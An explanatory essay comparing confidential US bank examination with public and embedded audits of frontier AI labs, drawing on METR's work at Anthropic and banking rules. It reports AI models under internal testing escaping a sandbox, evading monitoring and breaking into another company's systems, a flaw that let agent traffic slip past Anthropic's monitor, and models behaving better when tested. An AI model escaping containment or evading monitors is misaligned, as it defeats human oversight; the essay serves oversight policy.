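# Confidential supervisory examination and public audits for frontier AI labs

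## What are confidential examination and public audit, and why compare them for AI labs?

Confidential examination and public audit are two ways for outsiders to check a company whose mistakes could hurt people who have never dealt with it. In a confidential examination, a public authority sends examiners from its own staff to inspect the firm. The law requires the firm to let them in and answer their questions, and the authority keeps what it learns confidential. In a public audit, an outside body, usually a private one, assesses the firm and publishes its conclusions, though it may have to withhold some of the evidence. American banks undergo confidential examination. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly undergo public audits, and auditors have worked inside the labs' offices only since 2026.

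Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code lets examiners of national banks investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, some are resident examiners, who stay with one firm continuously and often have a desk there. Examinations lead to a supervisory rating, a grade that is known to the bank and its supervisors but not disclosed to the public.

Outsiders learn little about what happens in confidential examinations. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, restricted access to a new model called Mythos because it was good enough at finding software weaknesses to help attackers. Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026), citing unnamed people, reported that regulators then postponed some of their cybersecurity examinations of banks, which gave banks more time to understand the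 technology. It also reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was testing Mythos itself, and that examiners were still working with banks on cyber risk. Examiners' findings about any particular bank were confidential supervisory information, which a bank may not disclose without its supervisor's permission.

That autumn Anthropic went through a public audit of its own. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice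 as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

That conclusion is public, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

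### Four features that people run together

Each model is a bundle. It answers four separate questions in a particular way, and the answers need not travel together.

An examiner works for and answers to a public authority. A private evaluator may be a nonprofit, an accounting firm or a university team, and it answers to its own board, its funders or its client.

Another difference is whether the checkers are based inside the organization they check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the AI governance group GovAI, distinguishes assessments of fixed length, of flexible length and without an end date. Inspectors from the European Central Bank, for instance, get a lockable office inside a bank and read-only access to its systems, but the ECB sets the scope and timetable of their work in advance. Reviewers who stay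 longer will also learn things by accident. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site reviewers more in casual conversation than through formal channels, possibly including worries they have not raised with management. An embedded evaluator is a private assessor who works inside a lab in this way, with all or part of an employee's access.

Examinations and audits also differ in whether access is required by law or agreed by contract. A firm that refuses legally required access breaks the law. If access is agreed, the contract settles what the checker sees, and the firm can decline to sign or renew it. States usually compel access and private bodies usually have to ask for it, but an audit by a private body can also be compulsory. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

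Finally, publication is a matter of degree. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels: the public may get nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Redactions also affect how much the public learns, as METR's readers found.

With two answers to each question there are sixteen possible arrangements, and existing ones already fill a good number of them.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Resident? | Access | Findings |
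|---|---|---|---|---|
| US examination of a large bank | State | Often | Compelled | Secret |
| US inspection of a nuclear power plant | State | Yes | Compelled | Published |
| UK food hygiene inspection | State | No | Compelled | Published |
| International nuclear safeguards inspection | Intergovernmental agency | No | Agreed by treaty | Mostly secret |
| Security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One | Private | No | Agreed | Secret, until a court ordered the bank to hand it over |
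| METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report | Private | No | Agreed | Published |
| METR's work inside Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Private | Yes | Agreed | Published with redactions |

The 2025 review shows that a private body can see a lot of a lab's internal evidence without stationing staff there. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, some unredacted, answered its questions in writing, and let it interview key employees. METR then tried to mark where this nonpublic evidence had shaped its published conclusions.

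The combinations missing from the table are also possible. A legislature could require labs to host private evaluators permanently and forbid those evaluators to publish anything. It could also station government examiners at every lab and post their reports online. An argument for one feature is therefore rarely an argument for the whole combination. Someone can believe that labs should have no right to refuse an inspection without believing that the results should be secret. Someone who admires resident bank examiners may value their constant presence, their legal powers or the confidentiality of their work.

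### What there is to check at an AI lab

Until recently, most outside testing of AI was remote. The lab let an evaluator send prompts to a model that was nearly ready for release, and the evaluator studied the replies. This can reveal a good deal about capabilities, such as whether a model can find software vulnerabilities or help someone make a pathogen. But models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. The others are that serious harm may arise while a lab is using a model internally, well before release, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

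An incident in July 2026 had already illustrated those points. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A test of the final product could not have caught this because there was no final product yet. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

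Training is therefore one thing to check, including what data went in, what behaviour the process rewarded, and how intermediate versions of the model behaved. Another is how labs use AI internally. Labs now let AI agents write code, run experiments and monitor other models, so somebody has to check what those agents have permission to do and who would notice if they misbehaved. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. This is the earliest embedded assessment that Charnock and colleagues record. One flaw was that changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify agent traffic, which made it much less likely to monitor that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

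Security covers these internal controls and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Safety decisions are harder to test with software. Reviewers need documents, meetings and people willing to talk to find out whether a warning reached anyone senior, or whether the company delayed a release when its own policy called for it. This part of the work resembles a bank examination more closely.

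### Amodei's proposal and the banking precedent

The comparison with banks became topical on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents, similarly misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. In the three steps he proposed, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

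Amodei listed the evaluators first because without them nobody could verify the rest. He asked every frontier company to give a team from an outside organisation such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He cited banking as a precedent, which "sometimes involves regulatory 'supervisors' embedded along with employees". Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did, and Amodei called on governments to require the other frontier companies to match it.

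Elon Musk of xAI soon endorsed the essay, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team such access. The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what the evaluators publish. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, on terms that Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), judged to fall short of Altman's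 promise. By then Amodei wanted embedded evaluators written into law, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes them among five principles for legislation.

Bank examination is a precedent for Anthropic's arrangement with METR in one respect, which is that METR's people, like resident examiners, work inside the firm they are checking. In its other features the arrangement is close to the reverse of bank examination. METR is a private nonprofit with no public authority, it is there because Anthropic agreed to have it, and it publishes its conclusions, where an examiner would keep them secret. If governments made embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei has called for, access would no longer depend on a lab's agreement. But the evaluators would still be private and their findings public, so the result would still not be bank supervision.

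*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that bank supervisors are inside banks only because the government requires it, and that this kind of monitoring does not work without that compulsion and the threat of heavy fines. Karpf considers Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, a better comparison. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who holds that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

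This account of who holds the power is hard to dispute. But the claim that such monitoring does not work at all is too strong, since METR found real flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in March without legal authority. Still, the real test of an evaluator that depends on consent comes when it finds something the company badly wants to keep quiet, and a few months of cooperation cannot show how that would go. Charnock and colleagues also concede that a voluntary scheme exposes the companies that join to embarrassment and legal risk and spares those that stay away.

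### Three tests

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Government examinations could fail for the same reasons. This section therefore applies the same three tests (access, resources and influence on decisions) to every arrangement, whoever runs it.

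**Does it find problems?** A check meets this test if it finds problems that the lab had missed, or had known about and not disclosed. METR met it in three weeks of work in March, when it found several vulnerabilities nobody had known of. A clean report is harder to interpret, because the lab may have no such problems, or the checker may have had too little time, skill or access to find them.

**Does the lab fix the problems?** A finding protects people only once the lab acts on it, and speed matters when models change every few months. An authority can order the lab to fix a problem, while a private evaluator has to rely on persuasion, the company's board or the embarrassment of publication. Charnock and colleagues want each lab to make a senior employee answerable for the response and to publish which recommendations it will adopt, which would at least let outsiders keep track of them.

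**Does it give outsiders good reason for trust?** Trust is easy to produce and can be misplaced, so an arrangement passes this test if it makes people outside the lab more confident when the lab is safe and less confident when it is not. In a confidential examination, outsiders don't see the results, so they have to rely on the authority's competence and willingness to act. With a public audit, they can judge the published findings for themselves, but not anything that was redacted.

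Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows why this is a separate test. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two, with the possibility that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A confidential examiner could have raised the same gap with Anthropic, but the public would still have believed the vaguer sentence. METR told its readers about the gap, though they had to trust its account of the private figures. That trust is reasonable only if METR can report unwelcome findings without being penalised. More than a hundred researchers and heads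 of organisations asked for such protection in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's essay. Their conditions included editorial control for the evaluator, no payment that depends on the findings, and funding that would continue even if the conclusions were unflattering to the company.

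## How does a bank examination lead to a confidential rating?

A US bank examination produces a confidential grade from 1 to 5 and a confidential list of problems that the bank must fix. Three federal agencies do most of the examining. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the other state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks. These three agencies and the credit union regulator rate more than 8,500 institutions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

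Suppose the OCC is examining a national bank with $1 billion in assets.

### From the first request to the report

The examiners do not need the bank's consent or any suspicion of wrongdoing. Their statutory right to look into all of a bank's affairs is an example of visitorial power, a government's right to inspect certain corporations. In a rule issued with the FDIC in August, the OCC (2026) traces its authority to demand corrections to the same power and cites Supreme Court decisions that interpret that power broadly.

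Regulators generally examine small banks in good condition about every 18 months and other banks about every 12. The FDIC estimates in the same rule that, at those intervals, it carries out between 1,319 and 1,978 examinations a year at the 1,978 small banks it supervises.

An examination begins with planning, which takes a couple of months according to PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025). During this time, examiners gather data and decide what to look at. They ask for financial records, board papers, policies and evidence that internal controls work. PwC is a consultancy that wants banks to lead more of the process themselves, so its account leans towards the banks' complaints, but it describes the standard sequence.

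Some of these documents would be dangerous if they leaked. In July 2026 the three agencies agreed that a bank's management could flag "highly sensitive" material, such as network diagrams and detailed penetration test results, according to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026). Examiners may then read it at the bank instead of copying it to their own systems, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) reports that more than a year earlier the OCC had told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information. An agency examining AI labs would have the same problem protecting model weights and security plans.

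On site, the examiners test what the bank has told them. At the imaginary bank, they might pull a sample of loans, check whether the bank graded them honestly, and work out whether its reserves would cover the likely losses. They interview the managers who approved the loans and compare their answers with the loan files. Separate teams may look at information technology or compliance with consumer law.

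The examiners then write up their conclusions and usually discuss them with management before the report is final. Regional offices and headquarters may review the draft several times. PwC says the process can take up to two years from planning to the drafting of any enforcement order. The final report goes to the bank's board, and a bank that disagrees with an important conclusion can appeal within the agency.

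### Findings and follow-up

The supervisory findings are the part of the report that the bank must act on. The agencies call them matters requiring attention, or MRAs. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, an official review from June 2026, each MRA describes the deficiency and what the bank would look like without it. The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent category, matters requiring immediate attention.

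Suppose the imaginary bank has lent heavily to office developers, and the examiners find that staff approved many of the loans without up-to-date property valuations. The examiners issue an MRA. The board has to consider it, and management submits a plan with deadlines, orders new valuations and changes the loan approval procedure. Later, the examiners check that the changes work, or let the bank's internal auditors check if they trust them.

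An MRA is less than a legal order, and failure to comply with one is not in itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", the main legal ground for punishing a bank. But a bank that doesn't comply risks a lower rating from its examiners and an enforcement order from the agency, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine. In the extreme case, the FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance.

PwC complains that regulators take months or years to close a finding after a bank has submitted its final evidence. The OCC and the FDIC partly agree. They have often kept MRAs open after a bank had fixed the problem, because examiners wanted to see that the fix lasted. They now think this distracts boards and inflates the number of findings. But waiting is useful because a new procedure can lapse once the examiners have left.

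At the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve had 121 outstanding findings at the eight largest US banking groups, or about 15 each, and 1,007 at the 3,316 community banking organisations it supervises. The largest category of findings at the community organisations was information technology and operational risk, which includes cybersecurity.

### Resident teams at the largest banks

Supervision is continuous at a bank such as JPMorgan Chase or Citigroup. The agencies assign the bank a dedicated team, which carries out several examinations a year, perhaps on liquidity in one quarter and cybersecurity in another. Between examinations, the team reads the bank's internal reports and meets its managers.

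Much of this contact concerns matters that no regulation covers. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, writes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding but usually changes what the bank does. A resident team therefore has influence well beyond its formal findings, and the public sees even less of that influence than of the findings.

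Examination teams at different banks also conduct horizontal reviews together, examining the same subject at each firm and comparing the results. The Federal Reserve used to include nearly all of its large institutions just below the top eight in these reviews. Since the start of 2026 it has chosen smaller groups of similar firms, and it no longer criticises a firm merely for falling short of best practice.

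### What the ratings measure

Examiners turn their findings into ratings. CAMELS, the main rating system for banks, is named for the six things they grade: capital adequacy (whether the owners' money could absorb losses), asset quality (whether borrowers are likely to repay), management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank could meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk (how a change in interest rates or prices would affect the bank). Examiners grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

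Examiners may give some components more weight than others in that overall grade, the composite, which is not an average. Under the framework in force since 1996, they must give "special consideration" to management. The FFIEC (2026), the council through which the agencies set common standards, analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had influenced the composite most, particularly in recent years.

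Under the FFIEC's proposed new wording, a bank rated 1 gives no cause for concern and a bank rated 2 is fundamentally sound. A bank rated 3 raises some concern but appears unlikely to fail. At 4, failure is "a distinct possibility", and at 5 it is highly probable and the bank needs outside help immediately.

Different kinds of institution have different systems, which the Federal Reserve's review sets out.

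| System | Institutions | Components | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS | Banks, savings associations and credit unions | The six above | 1 to 5, with a composite |
| RFI | Holding companies with less than $100 billion in assets | Risk management, financial condition, impact on the group's banks | 1 to 5, with a composite |
| LFI | Large financial institutions, with $100 billion or more | Capital, liquidity, governance and controls | Four grades for each component, no composite |
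| ROCA | US branches and agencies of foreign banks | Risk management, operational controls, compliance, asset quality | 1 to 5, with a composite |

One banking group can therefore have several ratings. The OCC may give its national bank a CAMELS rating while the Federal Reserve gives the parent company an LFI rating.

There is some evidence that the grades contain information outsiders lack. The FFIEC cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025), who found that supervisory ratings were more informative about which banks would fail than balance-sheet figures alone. This suggests that examiners can find problems, though not necessarily that they can get them fixed.

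### What a downgrade costs

Suppose the missing valuations turn out to be part of a wider pattern of careless lending, and the OCC lowers the imaginary bank's management and overall ratings from 2 to 3.

The bank loses its legal status as "well managed". The FFIEC notes that this status lets a banking group expand in certain ways without asking first, so the group now has to ask. Buying a smaller competitor would have needed approval anyway, but the agency must consider the quality of the buyer's management, which it has just marked down. Tarullo observes that requiring approval for mergers and new branches gives supervisors indirect power over banks.

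Examiners will also come back sooner. Only small banks rated 1 or 2 can be examined every 18 months, so the imaginary bank will now be examined every 12 months.

Its deposit insurance may also cost more. Under the schedule the FDIC introduced in January 2023, the lowest initial rate for an established small bank is 5 cents a year per $100 of its assessment base if its composite rating is 1 or 2, and 8 cents if it is 3. The assessment base is roughly a bank's assets minus its equity. If this bank's base is $900 million, the minimum rises from $450,000 a year to $720,000. The actual premium depends on a formula that includes the component ratings.

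None of this requires an enforcement order or an announcement. Depositors and investors might notice that the bank had dropped its acquisition, but they would have to guess why.

### Who owns the secret

Confidential supervisory information law keeps the rating and findings private. Under the OCC's current rule, examination reports and supervisory letters belong to the OCC, including copies in the bank's own files. The bank may show them to its directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors when business requires it, and to consultants in some cases. Almost anyone else, including a company that wants to buy the bank, needs the OCC's prior approval to see them.

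The rule also cites possible criminal penalties under section 641 of title 18 of the US Code, which covers theft of government property and carries a fine or prison. In a proposal to rewrite the rule, the OCC (2026) notes that only the Department of Justice can prosecute, and that recent court decisions leave it unclear when the department would do so.

In court, the bank examination privilege lets an agency withhold its examiners' opinions and recommendations from people who are suing a bank, unless a judge decides that the need for them is great enough. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank cannot waive it. Agencies can also withhold the same documents from people who request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which has an exemption written specifically for bank examinations. An examination report stays confidential even after the bank has closed.

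Under the proposal, a bank could publish a business plan it wrote for its own purposes even if examiners had read it, but it could not publish what they thought of it. The plan would be confidential supervisory information in the OCC's hands but ordinary company information in the bank's. This distinction matters for any similar scheme at AI labs, because a badly drafted secrecy rule could stop a lab from disclosing its own safety data once an examiner had asked for a copy.

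Some information about banks' condition and supervision is public. Congress requires the agencies to publish final enforcement orders, so a settlement negotiated in secret normally becomes public once both sides sign it. Banks file public financial statements every quarter. The Federal Reserve publishes the results of its stress tests, which estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession. It also reports the total number of supervisory findings, without naming banks. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, the agencies publish each bank's grade for serving its local communities, including poorer neighbourhoods, even though they keep its examination rating confidential.

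The OCC's proposal, issued in August 2026, would let a bank share confidential information without approval in six situations, for example with an affiliate, a merger partner or a candidate for a senior job. Trade associations could receive anonymised material, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. The FDIC had proposed similar changes in June, as Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains.

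The OCC argues that the current rule gives too much weight to secrecy, interferes with ordinary business and makes it harder for the public to hold the agency to account. It would still keep most of the secrecy, because it believes that banks would be less candid if their answers might become public and that a leaked criticism could start a bank run. Banks' business partners would gain most from the changes. The general public would gain mainly from a presumption that the OCC will release records on request once they are 25 years old.

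### Where the system came from

State governments were examining banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government began doing so in 1863, when Congress created the OCC. *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025), a history by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta on which Tarullo draws, shows that supervisors' informal influence long rested on a threat they seldom wanted to carry out.

The early national banks issued their own banknotes and had to deposit government bonds to back them. If a bank broke this rule or another set by Congress, the OCC could close it. But closing a bank deprived a town of credit, often over a modest breach, so the OCC sometimes used the threat of closure to demand safer lending and overlooked the violation in return. A bank that was imprudent but broke no rule could ignore the demand. The Federal Reserve later bargained in a similar way with its power to lend to banks,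 and the FDIC with its power to insure them.

Congress gradually added penalties milder than closure. In 1966 it let the agencies order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. The common rating system followed in 1979. Examiners and banks were therefore discussing problems privately before most of the legal powers that now back examiners existed. A new authority for AI labs could have milder penalties from the start, but it would have no such tradition of informal compliance to rely on.

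### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound". During the 1966 debates, John Horne, a federal regulator of savings institutions, described it as conduct that was contrary to accepted standards of prudence and whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Some courts adopted his description.

The OCC and the FDIC replaced it on 2 November 2026 with a narrower definition, under which a merely possible loss is no longer enough. The conduct must still be imprudent, but it must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

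Under the same rule, examiners may issue an MRA for imprudent conduct only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, or if they could reasonably expect it to do so, or to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, under current or foreseeable conditions. They may also issue one for a breach of banking law, but the agencies intend to do this only for substantive breaches, such as repeated violations or self-dealing by insiders. For a lesser breach, they may still direct the bank to fix the problem without issuing an MRA. Any other weakness can only be a "supervisory observation". The bank may ignore an observation, and examiners may not ask for a plan, track whether the bank has acted, or turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it for years. They may still consider the underlying facts when they set the rating.

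At the imaginary bank, the examiners would now have to show that staff had skipped the valuations and broken the bank's own policy, and also explain why material losses could reasonably follow. The same test applies to weaknesses in computer security, although the agencies accept that unsupported operating systems and poor patching sometimes meet it. The misclassification flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring in March had no obvious financial cost, so examiners under the new banking standard could probably have raised it only as an observation. An AI regulator that copied bank supervision as it stands in late 2026 would need a different definition of harm.

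The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). In February 2026 the Fed began reviewing its outstanding safety-and-soundness findings, and by the end of March it had closed some and downgraded others to observations. The FDIC is also reviewing findings in its older categories and will either convert them into MRAs or close them, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. The OCC published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026), so outsiders can now read the instructions for writing a finding, but they still cannot read the findings themselves.

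Rating rules are moving in the same direction. In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed to end the special consideration given to management and, in general, to reserve management grades of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create material financial risk, unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets or serious breaches of law. Examiners would also stop grading management on how it responds to auditors and supervisors. A new test of whether large institutions are "well managed" took effect in January. A firm no longer loses that status because of a single moderate failing, and the share of large institutions that have it rose immediately.

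Bank supervisors also have fewer staff. Tarullo cites press reports that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent and that the OCC was losing jobs too. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Reserve announced it would organise supervision into five regions, each with one leader. The Federal Reserve still describes its examination of large institutions as continuous, but its examiners now rely more on the work of the OCC, the FDIC and the banks' own internal auditors.

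Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that "supervisory box-checking" can distract examiners from financial risk. She said in September that early results from a review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). The OCC and the FDIC similarly argue that examiners and boards have limited attention and should focus it on whatever could make the bank fail. The OCC expects to issue fewer findings, which it expects will save banks more than $100 million a year.

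Critics who commented on the rule replied that bad procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. They said supervisors who have to wait until harm is likely may be too late to prevent it, and may miss dangers that are improbable but very large. The agencies answered that their experience did not support the claim about procedures, and that they had deliberately set a lower standard for an MRA than for an enforcement order. They argued that examiners could have treated a steep rise in interest rates as foreseeable in 2022 and issued an MRA to Silicon Valley Bank on that basis. But the OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and, in the extreme case, lead to a bank's failure, though it considers this unlikely.

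Tarullo criticises the current light touch and the loss of staff, but he does not simply favour a return to the old system. The weaknesses at the banks that failed in 2023 had persisted under agency heads appointed by both parties. He argues that when agencies try to make supervision systematic, they can burden banks with needless demands and discourage examiners from using their judgment, which is the reason for having examiners. Bowman's complaint about box-checking is similar, but the two disagree about the remedy, since judgment requires experienced people who are allowed to act before losses appear.

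Outsiders will have trouble telling who is right. At banking organisations with less than $100 billion in assets, outstanding findings fell in 2025 to about their level before the 2023 failures and have fallen further in 2026. The Federal Reserve attributes part of this year's decline to its review of old findings. A lower count could therefore mean that banks have fixed their problems or that examiners have stopped counting some of them, and the documents that would show the reason are confidential.

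## How do outside audits of AI labs work, and what do they publish?

An outside audit of an AI lab usually ends in a public report, but the auditor's agreement with the lab largely determines how much evidence the report contains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that labs that open their internal records usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The lab can also influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the auditor may publish.

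METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations, done between March 2023 and September 2026, of what AI models could do on their own. Developers cooperated in twelve of them. METR did the other three, all on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement. In October 2025 METR published its first review of a company's whole argument that its models were safe, which is much closer to an audit than those evaluations are.

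### What a full audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues published the fullest proposal for frontier AI auditing in January 2026. Under their definition, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would compare the lab's conduct with regulations and industry best practice as well as with its own promises, because a lab that had promised very little could otherwise pass.

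The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. It would address deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. METR's reviews are narrower and concentrate on the risk that people lose control of AI. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment, so the proposal comes partly from people whose field would grow if it were adopted.

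Audits differ in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Suppose a lab claims that it never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the lab and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. It might test the model and read the lab's account of the training. At AAL-2, it sees more private information, relies less on the lab's statements and considers risks across the company, so it might check the training records and interview the engineers. At AAL-3, it would take even less for granted. It could rule out that the lab had deceived it in an important way, for instance with false records, only at AAL-4.

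When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the best existing practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. A determined lab could therefore still deceive an auditor working at AAL-2, the highest level now within reach. Bankers can deceive examiners too, but examiners can question bank officers under oath, so lying to them carries a legal risk.

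Deeper audits need more access, which can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a lab could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that the lab will not share directly. Labs have some reason to be careful about sharing material with outsiders. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

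An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because labs keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and to expire when any of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically study things that change slowly, such as safety culture, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

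Under the proposal, the company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The lab would have a chance to correct factual errors but should not have undue influence over the conclusions. A bank's board also receives the full examination report, but the bank's depositors do not get even a summary. Because readers of an audit summary would still have to trust the auditor, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body to supervise auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

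Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this emphasis on verification is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate as scientists do and to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Publication would let competitors learn safety techniques from one another, since labs find it hard to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Readers could also tell which evaluators were competent, so a lab would find it harder to get away with choosing a lenient one.

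These two views have different implications for redaction. When an accountant says that a company's accounts follow the accounting rules, readers know roughly what the accountant checked, so they don't need to see the invoices. AI has few such rules, so an evaluator's statement that a risk is "low" is a judgment call, and readers who can't see the evidence have little way to test it. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code.

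### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 METR published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses Anthropic's claim that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's report described nine ways this might happen, such as a model planting flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's control. METR's review goes through the argument claim by claim, grading the evidence and reasoning and stating whether METR agrees.

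METR could read the report with and without redactions, along with a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. Early on, it asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions its opinion would depend on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or its supporting documents. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

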